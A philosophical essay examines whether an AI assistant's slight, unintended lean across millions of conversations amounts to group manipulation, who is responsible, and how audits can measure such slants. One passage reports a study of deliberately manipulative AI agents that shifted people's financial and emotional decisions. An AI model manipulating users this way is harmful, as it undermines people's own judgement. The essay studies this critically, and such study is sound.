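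History also matters less to beliefs than to property. A stolen watch still belongs to its first owner after ten honest people have bought and sold it, but a belief can recover from a bad start. Suppose a man turned against hitting children because of a statistic that a campaigner had made up. If he later reads sound research and thinks the question through, his view no longer depends on the lie. A belief can also start well and become unjustified later. A woman who chose a good nursing home for her mother ten years ago may go on recommending it long after a worse company has taken it over. Her opinion was well founded, and nothing improper has influenced it since, but she should have checked whether the home was still good.

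Judging beliefs only by the steps that led to them is therefore too strict on beliefs that began badly and too lenient on beliefs that nobody has re-examined. Whether people can still find out that they are wrong matters as much as how they came to their beliefs.

### What persuasion can wear away

One form of Rawls's argument about money also applies to belief. Persuasion that is harmless in itself can weaken the conditions people need to judge well later, such as advice from independent sources and practice in thinking through moral problems.

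A person can lose independent advice even when each adviser's advice improves. Suppose the woman in the care example wants to know whether her father could live safely at home with a carer visiting twice a day. She asks five people and goes with the majority. Each of them is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The assistant is right 65% of the time, so one by one they start asking it and passing on its answer.

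| Advisers who repeat the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| One | 70.0% |
| Two | 68.4% |
| Three or more | 65.0% |

Every adviser who switches becomes more accurate. The first to switch also helps the woman, because the other four can still outvote the assistant. The third harms her most, because the assistant then decides the majority. Like the farmers who sold to their neighbour, the five advisers have done nothing wrong, and none of them could see the effect without knowing what the others were doing.

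She also loses a warning that the question is difficult. Five independent advisers of this quality would all agree only about 9% of the time, so she would usually have heard some disagreement. Once they all repeat the assistant, they always agree, whether it is right or wrong.

These figures depend on how often the assistant is right. If it were right more than 68.3% of the time, she would do better with five people who repeated its answer than with the original five, and at 90% she would be foolish to ignore it. Even on a question that may have no correct answer, such as how much she owes her father, people who had made different choices might mention something she had not considered.

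Moral reasoning is partly a skill that people learn by making hard decisions and helping others make them. A woman whose friends used to call her about their ageing parents has heard a dozen such problems and knows what people tend to regret. If her friends all ask the assistant instead, she gets less practice, and so do they. None of them loses much by skipping one phone call, but after twenty years there might be few people left who could explain what was wrong with a bad piece of advice about an ageing parent.

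This is a prediction, and the evidence for it is thin. The experiments on moral judgement were too short to measure a loss of skill. In the study of ordinary conversations with Claude, severe risks of users handing over their moral judgements were rare. An assistant could also improve the conditions for judgement, because some people have no friend to ring, and others might get more practice from an assistant that makes them put their thoughts into words. With property, Rawls could point to a familiar mechanism, in which wealth buys advantages that bring more wealth. Nobody has yet shown that influence over moral views grows the same way, although models that learn from their users' writing make it possible.

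People will also disagree about which conditions matter. A community that expects the young to follow their elders may not mind much if the young get little practice at deciding for themselves. But even such a community needs some way to tell wise elders from foolish ones, and that would be harder if all the elders began consulting the same source.

The argument also applies more to later views than to earlier ones. In the valley, the families who sold first made fair bargains, and what happened afterwards does not make those bargains unfair. People who asked the assistant in its first year could still ring a sister who had thought the matter through for herself. Someone who gets the same answer twenty years later may have nobody like that to ring. The society's change of view could then have begun legitimately and become less legitimate over time, even though the assistant's answers stayed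 the same.

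## Manipulation of a group when no member is gravely wronged

Rawls and Young wrote about wealth and housing. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar make a similar argument about automated influence. This is their term for using AI to analyse people's data and target them with something intended to change their behaviour, such as an advertisement, a search ranking or a recommended video. They conclude that automated influence can manipulate a group while doing little wrong to any one member.

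### Personal claims and social structures

Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a practice. In an interactional critique, the critic examines whether dealings between particular parties harmed anyone. This kind of critique rests on what Benn and Lazar call self-authenticating claims, which are enough by themselves to give other people a duty. A tenant has such a claim against a landlord who reads her letters, whether or not anyone else takes her side.

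A structural critique concerns the combined effects of many such dealings. It covers who ends up with power, knowledge and resources, how people stand in relation to one another, and whether effects too small to matter to each person matter at scale. Nobody has a self-authenticating claim to one distribution of power over another, so Benn and Lazar think a society has to decide such questions collectively. Abolitionists needed allies to end slavery, but their case against it would have been just as good without any. The case for a nation's independence, however, largely disappears if the nation doesn't want to be independent.

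They use privacy to explain why they think individual claims are not enough. A company may need detailed data from only a fifth of its users to train a model that infers sensitive facts about the rest. A user who guards her data then gains almost nothing, because the company can infer those facts about her using data that other people chose to share. Asking each user for consent doesn't solve this problem, even if the company asks honestly.

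### Stochastic manipulation

Benn and Lazar count it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to make choices that advance her goals, for instance by preying on her emotions or biases. This can be done openly. It is wrong partly because it overrides her will and partly because it treats her as an inferior.

They think some online advertising manipulates people, but not very effectively. A targeted advertisement has only a small chance of changing what a given person does, and people seem harder to sway when more is at stake. Even if an advertisement persuades someone not to vote, she loses little herself, because her vote would almost certainly not have decided the election.

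A small chance of influencing each person can still matter a great deal to a group. In a hypothetical case of stochastic manipulation, a candidate is 4,000 votes behind, and her consultant targets 500,000 of her rival's supporters with messages that each have a 0.5% chance of working. About 2,500 switch sides, which changes the margin by about 5,000, and she wins by about 1,000.

Benn and Lazar add that manipulating a group exploits a weakness of groups, whose members often fail to coordinate and end up making choices that suit each of them but hurt them all. For example, Amazon nudges shoppers toward products with its Prime badge. Each shopper may get a good deal, but together their purchases help put Amazon's competitors out of business.

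### Why a long shot might be a smaller wrong

Benn and Lazar deny that stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the people whose decisions it changes. Their argument has four steps:

1. Manipulation wrongs its victim by damaging her autonomy and by showing her disrespect.
2. If it succeeds, the damage to her autonomy is the same whatever the odds were.
3. The disrespect is greater when the manipulator was more likely to succeed.
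4. So, other things equal, a long shot that happens to succeed wrongs its victim less than a near-certainty does.

Benn and Lazar defend this conclusion by assuming the opposite and deriving something hard to believe. Suppose the consultant manipulates Beth with a method that almost always works. He then tries a method with a 4% chance of success on 25 other people, and it works only on Carl. Assume that he wrongs Carl as gravely as Beth. Benn and Lazar hold that when success is a matter of luck, a failed attempt can't be much less wrong than a successful one. The other 24 would then have complaints almost as serious as Carl's, and therefore as Beth's, but their complaints are obviously much weaker than hers. They conclude that the consultant wrongs Carl substantially less than Beth.

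The idea that the odds still matter after the harm has happened comes from Lazar's work on killing. Lazar (2015) used it to explain why killing innocent civilians in war is worse than killing innocent soldiers, since the civilians were more likely to be innocent. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) describes a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that someone was there. In the other, she had heard a voice that might have come from a television, and put the chance at 80%.

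Bruce dies either way, but Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more in the second version. By going ahead at 80%, she treats sparing an innocent life as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. Going ahead at 1% implies only that she treats it as worth at most 100 times the profit. She also makes Bruce less secure, because she shows she would go ahead in a wider range of situations.

### Whether the discount applies to a crowd

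The argument about Beth and Carl depends heavily on the claim that failed and successful long shots are almost equally wrong. That is doubtful if damage to autonomy is a large part of the wrong, because Carl is the only long-shot target who suffered any. Suppose we give 10 points for lost autonomy and up to 10 for disrespect, in proportion to the method's chance of success. If the method used on Beth works 90% of the time, her complaint scores 19, Carl's scores 10.4, and each of the other 24 scores 0.4. The 24 have hardly any complaint, as seems right, but Carl's is still more than half as serious as Beth's. So one can accept that long shots show less disrespect and still think that people have a serious complaint when a long shot succeeds on them.

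*Risky Killing* also gives a reason to doubt that the disrespect is smaller. Lazar asks whether the disrespect depends on the chance of killing Bruce in particular or of killing anyone innocent. He leans toward the second answer, though he has no settled view. Suppose there is still an 80% chance that someone is in the building, but Allie knows it could be any one of ten people, each equally likely. The chance that Bruce is there is then only 8%, but Allie doesn't seem to wrong him any less.

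On this reasoning, the consultant should consider his chance of manipulating at least one person, which is about 64% if each of the 25 people has a 4% chance of being manipulated. In the care example, the lean has about a 1% chance of changing any given person's decision, but among ten million people it is practically certain to change someone's. If the company had chosen the lean to steer people, the low odds for each person would hardly reduce the disrespect.

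If the company chose the lean, it did so once, in its policy, and it could expect the total effect. A defender of the discount could reply that Allie sets off one explosion, whereas the company has ten million separate conversations, but the company didn't decide what to emphasise in each one separately.

Intention complicates the comparison further. In a case Lazar discusses, Allie spins the barrel of a revolver, aims at Bruce and kills him. Derek Parfit thought the number of bullets made no difference to how wrong this was. Lazar replies that if the barrel had 1,000 chambers, loading 999 of them would surely be worse than loading one. He suggests that people overlook the difference because the malice is so bad that they notice little else. Deliberate manipulation is more like the revolver case than the demolition, so even if Lazar is right, its wrongness may depend less on the odds of harm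 than on its purpose.

Contractualists, who judge actions by whether they can be justified to each person affected, have a related dispute. Some weigh a person's complaint by the risk she faced beforehand, others by what happened to her. In the care example, the first view gives ten million people a complaint about a 1% risk, while the second gives 100,000 people a complaint about a changed decision. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with both views and proposes counting the harms that occur as well as the risks people have to live with.

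If the lean was bad for the people it moved, that proposal would give the 100,000 more than a token complaint. But none of them could prove she was one of the 100,000, because on the earlier figures about 5.1 million people took the job, and only one in fifty of them would otherwise have stayed.

### Power and distrust

Benn and Lazar's main objection to stochastic manipulation is that it lets a few people exercise far too much power over everyone else. This objection doesn't depend on how gravely the manipulation wrongs individuals. It would apply even if the better candidate had won the election, because the consultant had an influence on the result that no ordinary voter could match.

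Benn and Lazar also think online influence damages a society's ability to decide things together. People tend to believe that it works on others but not on themselves. Benn and Lazar compare this to living among Cylons, robots that look exactly like people and that a central controller can reprogram. Trust suffers even if nobody knows how many Cylons there are. Someone who suspects that her neighbour's opinions come from a controller has little reason to argue with him, and even less to change her mind because of what he says.

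Influence can cause this distrust even when it doesn't work, as long as people believe it does. Only the companies know how well it works, which Benn and Lazar also find objectionable. They imagine that something in the water might be turning people into Cylons, and that the only private company that can test for it keeps the results secret.

The argument from distrust can also count against critics of technology. If targeted advertising has little effect, people who warn that it controls the public are giving citizens a reason to distrust one another. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, collects evidence that such advertising often fails. About a third of clicks on display advertisements are accidental or come from bots, and the share of people who click on banner advertisements has fallen from 44% in 1994 to under 1%. Benn and Lazar already accept that the effect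 on each person is small, so this evidence doesn't refute them. Their argument from power does need the total effect to be large enough to matter, but click rates can't establish whether it is.

White instead locates the harm in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone who cares about her health buys a step counter, and her step count gradually replaces health as her goal. If she then stops noticing what the step count leaves out, her values have collapsed. She can still pay attention to other things but is no longer motivated to.

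This could happen in the care example, because salaries and promotions are easier to compare than afternoons with a father. But White's direct evidence is limited. In one of the experiments he cites, people who had learned to associate a colour with money were slower at a later task when the colour appeared. He acknowledges that such conditions are unlike life online.

### A group effect without a manipulative conversation

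Benn and Lazar assume that individuals are manipulated at least modestly. In the care example, they aren't manipulated at all on most of the accounts discussed earlier, and nobody is trying to change how the society treats its old people. Benn and Lazar's definition of stochastic manipulation requires only a small effect on each person and a larger one on the group, but taken literally it would cover far too much. An accurate leaflet about vaccination is unlikely to change a particular reader's mind, yet it may well raise the vaccination rate.

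Whether a group has been manipulated could depend on the purpose of whoever influenced it. A politician who redraws electoral boundaries to keep her party in power has rigged the election, even if she deceives no voters, stops none from voting, and gives those moved to a different district little to complain about personally. Similarly, suppose a developer wanted a more career-minded society and spread its influence so thinly that every conversation passed every test. It would be reasonable to say that the developer had manipulated the society, because it would be relying on people's inability to see one another's conversations.

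If the boundaries instead followed an old river and happened to favour one party, nobody would have rigged them, but there would still be a good reason to redraw them. The unintended lean in the care example is similar, and calling it manipulation adds an accusation that the facts don't support.

The argument from concentrated power still applies, because Benn and Lazar object to a few people having the means to influence so many. The company has those means whether or not it knows about the lean, and it could change what ten million people read next month. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) describes automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar expects products based on large language models to transform economic and political life further. But a slight lean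 doesn't determine what an assistant's users may know.

Lazar's account of disrespect is less useful here because it counts the probability that the agent sincerely assigned to the harm, rather than the one a reasonable person would have assigned. A company that measured a lean and kept it therefore shows some disrespect, but a company that never imagined a lean shows none. If the second company did wrong by failing to check, Lazar's account can't explain why.

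### From advertising to conversation

Benn and Lazar's argument applies to conversational AI most easily where it concerns scale. One company can reach millions of people through one policy, and none of them can see what it tells the others. Benn and Lazar's comparison with untested water applies less well, because an outside auditor can test an assistant's answers, though only the company can see how its users respond at scale.

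Conversations also probably don't always have a low chance of changing people's decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral AI agent with manipulative ones that discussed financial and emotional decisions with people. The kind of agent accounted for 5% to 16% of the variation in how people rated particular options. A developer who used a manipulative agent on everyone might have a good chance of success with each person. By Benn and Lazar's reasoning, the developer would then gravely wrong many of them, and the manipulation would hardly be stochastic. Their low-odds argument fits a slight lean much better, but a lean is also the hardest case to call manipulation if it is unintended.

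People also ask an assistant for advice, whereas an advertisement usually reaches them uninvited. The assistant's influence is therefore easier to justify, because they can question the answer or ask for the other side. But they ask about decisions that matter to them, often with no fixed view. Evidence that people resist advertising when the stakes are high may not apply to advice they have requested.

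Benn and Lazar's worries about personalised feeds apply only partly to the care example. They argue that such feeds split the public into groups that see different things, while the assistant in the example gives everyone the same emphasis. They also think the worst online manipulation comes from other people, whose lies and provocations are promoted by recommendation systems because such content holds attention. An assistant usually writes its own answers, so it can manipulate people without anyone else's involvement. White suggests that if language models make automated influence more effective, they will do so by shaping people's values and motivations, without literally controlling anyone. This is closer to the care example than anything in Benn and Lazar's discussion of advertising.

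### Being manipulated without a manipulator

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, offers another way to describe unintended influence. He separates what a manipulator does from what happens to the person manipulated. On his account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way, whether or not there is a manipulator.

The injustice has to be more than a distant cause. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains a piano. She plays to pass the time and comes to love it. Klenk doesn't count that love as manipulated, because she could have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. He contrasts her with Vasanti, whom Martha Nussbaum describes, and who after years of abuse by her husband thought of it as a normal part of marriage.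 Vasanti's beliefs and preferences might be consistent, and she might endorse them, but the fault lies in the injustice that produced them.

In the care example, whether anyone was manipulated depends on where the lean came from. Suppose the assistant says less about care because carers, who for generations were mostly women whom nobody paid or published, wrote little of its training text. Klenk draws on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that a group can suffer an injustice when its exclusion leaves a society without the concepts to make sense of the group's experience, even if nobody now maintains that injustice. If an injustice of this kind explains the lean, the 100,000 people who would otherwise have stayed near their parents were manipulated, and the other five million who took the job were not. The odds make no difference. If the lean arose by accident rather than from injustice,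 nobody was manipulated, although the same number of people moved.

Klenk's account probably covers too much. He says a city manipulates residents if its underpasses are so low that some people can't reach a public beach. Those people seem excluded rather than manipulated, since they may know where they want to go and why they can't get there. The account also needs a theory of what people are entitled to. Klenk supposes, for illustration, that they are entitled to the truth, but the assistant told them nothing false. The dispute is over whether they are also entitled to an even emphasis.

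### Remedies that create more power

Benn and Lazar admit their argument leads to an impasse. The problems they describe arise because people can't coordinate, and the usual solution is an authority that can hold everyone to common standards. But that authority would have more power over people's digital lives than anyone has now. A large platform could protect its users from other companies' tracking while keeping its own access to their data. It could promote reliable information over engaging content, but would then be deciding what was good for people to read. Benn and Lazar think giving governments this access would be even worse, because governments already have so much power. Breaking up the companies might start a race to the bottom.

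Correcting the lean in the care example raises the same difficulty. The company would have to decide how much attention family duty deserves and apply its decision to ten million people. An influence that nobody had chosen would become deliberate. If a ministry set the emphasis instead, it would answer to voters, at least in a democracy, but it would also be telling citizens how to weigh their parents against their careers.

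Some remedies require less power than others. If companies had to publish tests of what their assistants emphasise, people could allow for any slant without anyone prescribing the right balance. In a later paper on legitimacy, as the MINT Lab summarises it, Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and warns that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. *Build Agent Advocates, not Platform Agents* (2025), which Lazar wrote with Sayash Kapoor and Noam Kolt, recommends AI agents that users control. According to the MINT Lab, the paper's proposals include broad public access to models and computing power, open standards and market regulation.

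A regulator would still need power to enforce such rules, but keeping a market open is a narrower task than deciding what people should read. User control would help less with a slant that many assistants share. Even if the woman in the care example had an assistant that worked only for her, it could emphasize the same things as everyone else's if they all ran on similar models, and she would have no reason to change a setting she didn't know was wrong.

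Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) think that AI agents can help to repair democracy as well as damage it. But they argue that a public can't hand over setting its agenda, forming its will and making the final choice without losing what makes doing these things worthwhile. Changing a society's view of what children owe their parents is partly a matter of forming its will. If they are right, removing the assistant's lean would not be enough, because even a perfectly balanced assistant could not form the society's will on its behalf.

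## Who is responsible for an effect that no single conversation produces

If the assistant's lean needs correcting, someone has to correct it, but every conversation can be excused on the grounds that it had almost no effect by itself. Derek Parfit examined this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case he called the Harmless Torturers.

At first, a thousand torturers have one victim each, and each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any one turn makes, but by the end he is in agony. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

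Parfit thought the torturers were still acting wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Each torturer knows he belongs to a group inflicting agony. By the same reasoning, it could be wrong to give an answer that has no noticeable effect on anyone if it is one of ten million similar answers that together do harm.

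### Whether one act makes a difference

The obvious objection is that a torturer who stays at home helps nobody. If pressing the button is wrong because of what the victims suffer, not pressing it should spare them some suffering. But they would be in the same agony without him, so it is unclear what reason he has to stop.

Shelly Kagan replied in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that some torturer must make a difference. Suppose someone asks a victim after every turn whether he feels worse than he did at the start. His answer is no after the first turn and yes after the last, so it must change at some turn. No torturer knows whether the answer will change on his turn, but each takes a small chance of doing substantial harm, and Kagan thought this was enough to make pressing the button wrong. Julia Nefsky objected the same year that the victim's answer could change without any change in how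 he feels, because "worse" is a vague word. Similarly, if a man loses his hair one strand at a time, people will at some point start calling him bald, even though losing no single strand made him bald.

This dispute matters less for decisions in the care example, because each person either goes or stays. On the earlier figures, the lean changes about one decision per hundred conversations. Kagan's reasoning therefore applies without his disputed claim about pain, and nobody can defend the lean by saying that single conversations never change anything. The slower change in what people consider normal is more like the torture case. If ten million conversations together lower the average weight that people in the society give to family duty by half a point, each conversation lowers it by 0.00000005 points.

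Parfit's principle also requires the acts to do harm together. Everyone agrees that agony is bad for the victims, but people in the care example disagree about whether their society is worse off for giving careers more weight. One could adapt the principle to legitimacy and say that an answer is at fault if it belongs to a set that changes a society's views in an unacceptable way, but only someone who already knows which ways are unacceptable could apply it.

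The source of the rest of the change matters too. In another of Parfit's cases, only one torturer turns up for work, and the victims are already in as much pain from natural causes as if their switches had been turned 500 times. He presses his button once. This has the same effect as one press on an ordinary day, but he no longer belongs to a group that is torturing anyone. If he acts wrongly, it must be because of the imperceptible pain he adds himself. Similarly, if rising rents caused most of the change in how people treat their parents, the company can't be blamed for the whole change merely because its assistant pushed in the same direction.

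### Blame and shared responsibility

Young answered the problem of small contributions differently. She thought people too often look for somebody to blame and, when they find nobody, conclude that the outcome was just a misfortune. In her 2003 lecture she contrasted this liability model with political responsibility, which she later called the social connection model.

| | Liability model | Social connection model |
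|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Those whose actions caused the harm; finding them usually clears others | Everyone whose actions help to produce the injustice, sometimes including its victims |
| What went wrong | Somebody departed from acceptable conduct | Normal, accepted conduct produces the injustice |
| Direction in time | Mainly backward, to punish or compensate | Mainly forward, to change the process |
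| What it requires | A definite penalty or remedy | Working toward a result, with discretion about how |
| How people carry it | Each answers for a particular act | They share it and act on it together |

Young kept the liability model for people who do specific wrongs. But in Sandy's case, the landlord who sold her building did nothing that law or custom forbade, and nobody could trace her search for a flat to any one buyer or planner.

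In the earlier case, a man has to give up his job to look after his father. On the social connection model, his employer, neighbours who repeated the assistant's advice, and the man himself all share responsibility for changing this. Young thought that the people worst affected should often take the lead, because they have most at stake and can best judge whether a remedy would work. That is a lot to expect of someone who is already nursing his father, though having this responsibility doesn't mean he is to blame for anything.

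One objection is that the model makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young answered that people can decide what to do by considering how their actions connect them to the injustice, how much power they have over it, whether they benefit from it and how much they have an interest in changing it. Alasia Nuti goes further and blames powerful agents such as states, which can influence whole structures, but not ordinary people, whose individual contributions hardly matter. Marin (2024) objects in *Structural Responsibility* that ordinary people also have power if they act together from the positions they hold. Young credited students who campaigned against sweatshops with persuading their universities to act, and Marin thinks they succeeded partly because the public saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable. In the care example, a hospital that buys the assistant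 for its patients could refuse to renew the contract until the company tested it for a lean, whereas a patient could only write a letter.

### One policy behind ten million answers

A company that runs an assistant doesn't fit either model neatly. It may have followed every accepted practice, like Sandy's landlord, and may not have intended any effect on family duty. But Young gave up on blame in such cases because the causes were so hard to disentangle, and much of that disentangling is easier with a single assistant. An experiment that compared the assistant with a version without the lean could estimate how many decisions the lean changes, which in the care example is about 100,000 a year. Nobody could say which 100,000, but that doesn't remove responsibility. If a water company's treatment process gave an extra 1% of its customers a stomach illness, the company would have caused those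 illnesses even though no patient could prove that hers was one of them.

The company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that each conversation hardly mattered. In Parfit's first arrangement, a torturer who turned one switch a thousand times couldn't defend himself by saying that no single turn hurt. The ten million conversations happen to different people, but they all follow from the same training and decision to release the model.

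Calling this a single choice simplifies what happens inside a company. One team picks the training text, another designs the ratings, and perhaps hundreds of people compare answers without noticing that they slightly prefer the ambitious ones, so none of them chose the model's lean toward ambitious answers. But Young accepted that the liability model can treat a corporation as a single agent, and this company decided to release the AI model and can decide to change it.

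Other people also affect the answers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, other companies direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. If an employer builds a staff adviser on someone else's model and tells it to emphasise promotion, the employer is mainly responsible for the result. If the model already had that emphasis, the employer may not know about it, and that responsibility falls on the company that trained the model.

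How much blame the company deserves depends heavily on what it knew. On the liability model, ignorance usually reduces blame only if it is excusable. This helps with a case that Lazar's account of disrespect couldn't explain, in which a company never imagined that its assistant had a lean. If the company could have checked by running a few thousand automated questions, and ten million people relied on the answers, its ignorance is hard to excuse. But it would be to blame for failing to check, which is much less serious than deliberately changing a society's morals. And if it couldn't test everything at once, it might reasonably have started with medical errors.

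### When several developers share a lean

Now suppose that five companies run the assistants, and each serves two million of the people who ask. All five assistants lean the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar text, and each company's assistant changes about 20,000 decisions a year as a result. A company that corrects its own assistant still makes a real difference, so it has nothing like the torturer's excuse.

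The excuse returns if no company alone could have kept a total from falling below a threshold. Suppose a region has 1,000 volunteers who sit with old people, and the scheme loses its public grant if the number falls below 996. Each of the five leans reduces the number by two, so 990 remain and the scheme closes. If one company had corrected its assistant, 992 would have remained, and if two had done so, 994 would have remained, which is still too few. Saving the scheme would have taken at least three companies, so each can truthfully say that the scheme would have closed even if it had corrected its own assistant.

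Parfit discussed a simpler version, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter alone made a difference, but together they killed him. Parfit proposed that the group who together harm someone is the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This correctly picks out both shooters, but it gives no single answer for the volunteers, because any three of the five companies fit the definition, which makes ten possible groups.

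The shooters also knew what they were doing, whereas a company may know about its own lean but not that its competitors share it, so it can't know that it belongs to a group with a large joint effect. It may also fear that if it corrects its answers, users will prefer a rival's more flattering ones. If they all moved to the rival, the company would lose its customers without changing any decisions.

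Young's model works better here than blame does. The companies could share their test results, or agree to publish them on the same day so that none suffers for going first. Agreeing on how much weight parents deserve would be riskier, because the five companies together would have more control over the question than any of them had before, and users could no longer turn to a rival that answered differently.

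### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic observes in its constitution for Claude that all copies of a model generation have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. This is a good reason for Anthropic's advice to treat replies as policies. If a copy of Claude added a sentence about promotion because one sentence could hardly matter, it would be reasoning badly, since the other copies would probably add the same sentence.

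Anthropic also tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to encourage independent thinking, and to protect the way groups form their views. The dangers it lists include excessive dependence on AI and "a homogenization of views". But a model that guarded only against growing uniformity could miss the lean in the care example.

Two other provisions come closer to covering the care example. Anthropic says Claude must not try to create a false impression through "selective emphasis". That doesn't quite cover the case, because the assistant wasn't trying to create any impression and the woman didn't come away with a false belief. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what people ask it to do, and nobody in the example asked for more about careers.

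Human agency is one of the five values in OpenAI's revised Model Spec. According to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a user really wants or "what future society should choose". The model may raise information and consequences that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its guess about her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

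This guidance would stop a model from pushing people toward careers because it thought a more ambitious society would be better. But it could also push many users in the same direction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user might recognise on reflection that a choice which seems harder now better serves her deeper commitments. This is sensible advice for one person. If an assistant suggested it to everyone with an ailing parent, more of them would probably stay, and a rule meant to protect people's independence would have pushed ten million of them toward family duty.

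OpenAI addresses scale most directly in its red lines, the commitments that apply to all uses of its models. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let people use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. According to Mowshowitz, the red lines did not change in the new version. They fit a government running a propaganda campaign better than an emphasis in the models' answers that nobody is using for a purpose.

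OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes looking after society as a whole the company's job rather than the model's. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. This division of labour is reasonable when the problem is a lean across many conversations. While talking to one person, the assistant usually can't see what it is telling everyone else, and if it tried to compensate for a lean it only suspected, it might create a new one. But because OpenAI has told the model not to take charge of the results, the company has to watch the overall pattern itself.

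Written instructions are also only evidence of what a company intends. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' statements about how their models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Using the developers' own models as judges sets a fair minimum standard, since a company's model should at least pass when the company's own model is the judge. But a judge that shares the tested model's lean could easily rate slanted answers as balanced.

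### How auditors look for a lean

An auditor has to collect many of a model's answers to find out what they have in common. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) chose 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree most. The survey covers subjects such as religion, democracy and divorce. He put each question to Claude Sonnet 4 five times and compared the answers with national averages from 90 countries.

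He also turned every question into a request for advice. For example, he replaced a question asking Claude to rate homosexuality from 1 to 10 with a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out and whose own parents want him to condemn it. A Claude model then judged where each piece of advice would fall on the survey's scale. A person separately rated 40 of the answers, and those ratings closely matched the model's.

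Claude's survey answers were most like those of Germany, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya was last, at 0.28. On most questions, Claude's position lay beyond the average of every country. Some people may still share those positions, because a national average combines people who disagree and so rarely lies near the end of a scale. Anyone who firmly answers 10 out of 10 will often be beyond every country's average. The comparison shows that Claude takes clear positions, and that on divisive questions they resemble those of some societies much more than others.

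Other results bear more directly on responsibility. Of the 47 survey questions with at least two usable responses, 40 got the same answer every time, though Pourdavood had set the model to vary its wording as much as the system allowed. He also repeated the requests for advice with an opening sentence that named one of 12 countries, from Sweden to Bangladesh, as the writer's own. Claude adjusted its tone somewhat, but the position behind its advice didn't detectably change. If the same is true of advice about parents, a woman in Lagos and a woman in Stockholm get much the same emphasis, and neither can avoid it by saying where she lives.

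The study can't establish where these values came from. Pourdavood suspects that Anthropic's written principles reinforce a bias already present in the training text, but he had no version of Claude trained without them for comparison. Sonnet 4 also dates from May 2025 and is several generations old. The cause matters less for responsibility than it might seem, because Anthropic chose the principles, trained the model on the text and released the result.

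Anthropic used a different method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair approached a contested political question from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether a model had helped both sides equally well, for instance by arguing as thoroughly and with as much evidence for each. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

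Pairs could help in the care example, where nobody knows how much space a father's illness deserves. An auditor could write one message from a woman who is inclined to take the job and an otherwise identical one from a woman who is inclined to stay. If the assistant asks the second woman whether she has considered her career, but doesn't ask the first whether she has considered her father, it is treating them differently, and the auditor can see this without deciding who is right. But a judge that scores one pair at a time may miss a very slight difference that appears in every pair. To find it, the auditor would have to measure something in every answer and average the results. If the share of an answer devoted to the job has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 400 answers from each of two versions of the assistant would be enough to detect a difference of two points between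 them, with the same chances of error as in the earlier calculation for people.

An audit of this sort is cheap, but because it involves no human subjects, it can't establish how the answers affect the people who read them. Readers might discount the extra sentence about promotion or soon forget it. They might have heard even more about careers from the colleagues they would otherwise have asked. A clean audit wouldn't prove that the assistant had no influence either, since talking a problem through may shift people's priorities even when the answers favour neither side. The World Values Survey asks people whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, so a researcher could track that belief over the years. But even if she found both a lean in the assistant's answers and a change in opinion, she would still need an experiment to establish whether one caused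 the other.

Once a company's audit has measured a lean, the company can no longer say it didn't know. It knowingly keeps or changes the lean, even if nobody has yet shown how much the lean affects people.

### A test from competition law

European competition law has a method for assessing contracts that do harm only in combination. Stergios Delimitis ran a pub in Frankfurt, which he leased from the brewery Henninger Bräu under a contract that required him to buy its beer. After the lease ended, they disputed money the brewery had kept from his deposit, and a German court asked the European Court of Justice whether the contract had broken the competition rules. One pub's contract could hardly affect the German beer trade, but many other pubs had similar contracts, and together these might leave a new brewery with nowhere to sell its beer.

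In its 1991 judgment, the Court held that a contract falls under the prohibition only if two conditions hold. The first is that competitors have real difficulty entering the market or expanding in it. A large number of similar contracts isn't enough to show this. A court also has to consider how many pubs are free of such contracts, how long the contracts last, and whether a newcomer could open its own pubs or buy a brewery that already has some.

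The second condition is that the contract contributes significantly to closing the market. The Court looked at all of the brewery's contracts together, including how many pubs they tied and for how long. A small brewery that ties its pubs for many years may contribute as much as a larger one that regularly releases its pubs. If a brewery's contracts contribute only insignificantly, they remain lawful even when the market as a whole is closed.

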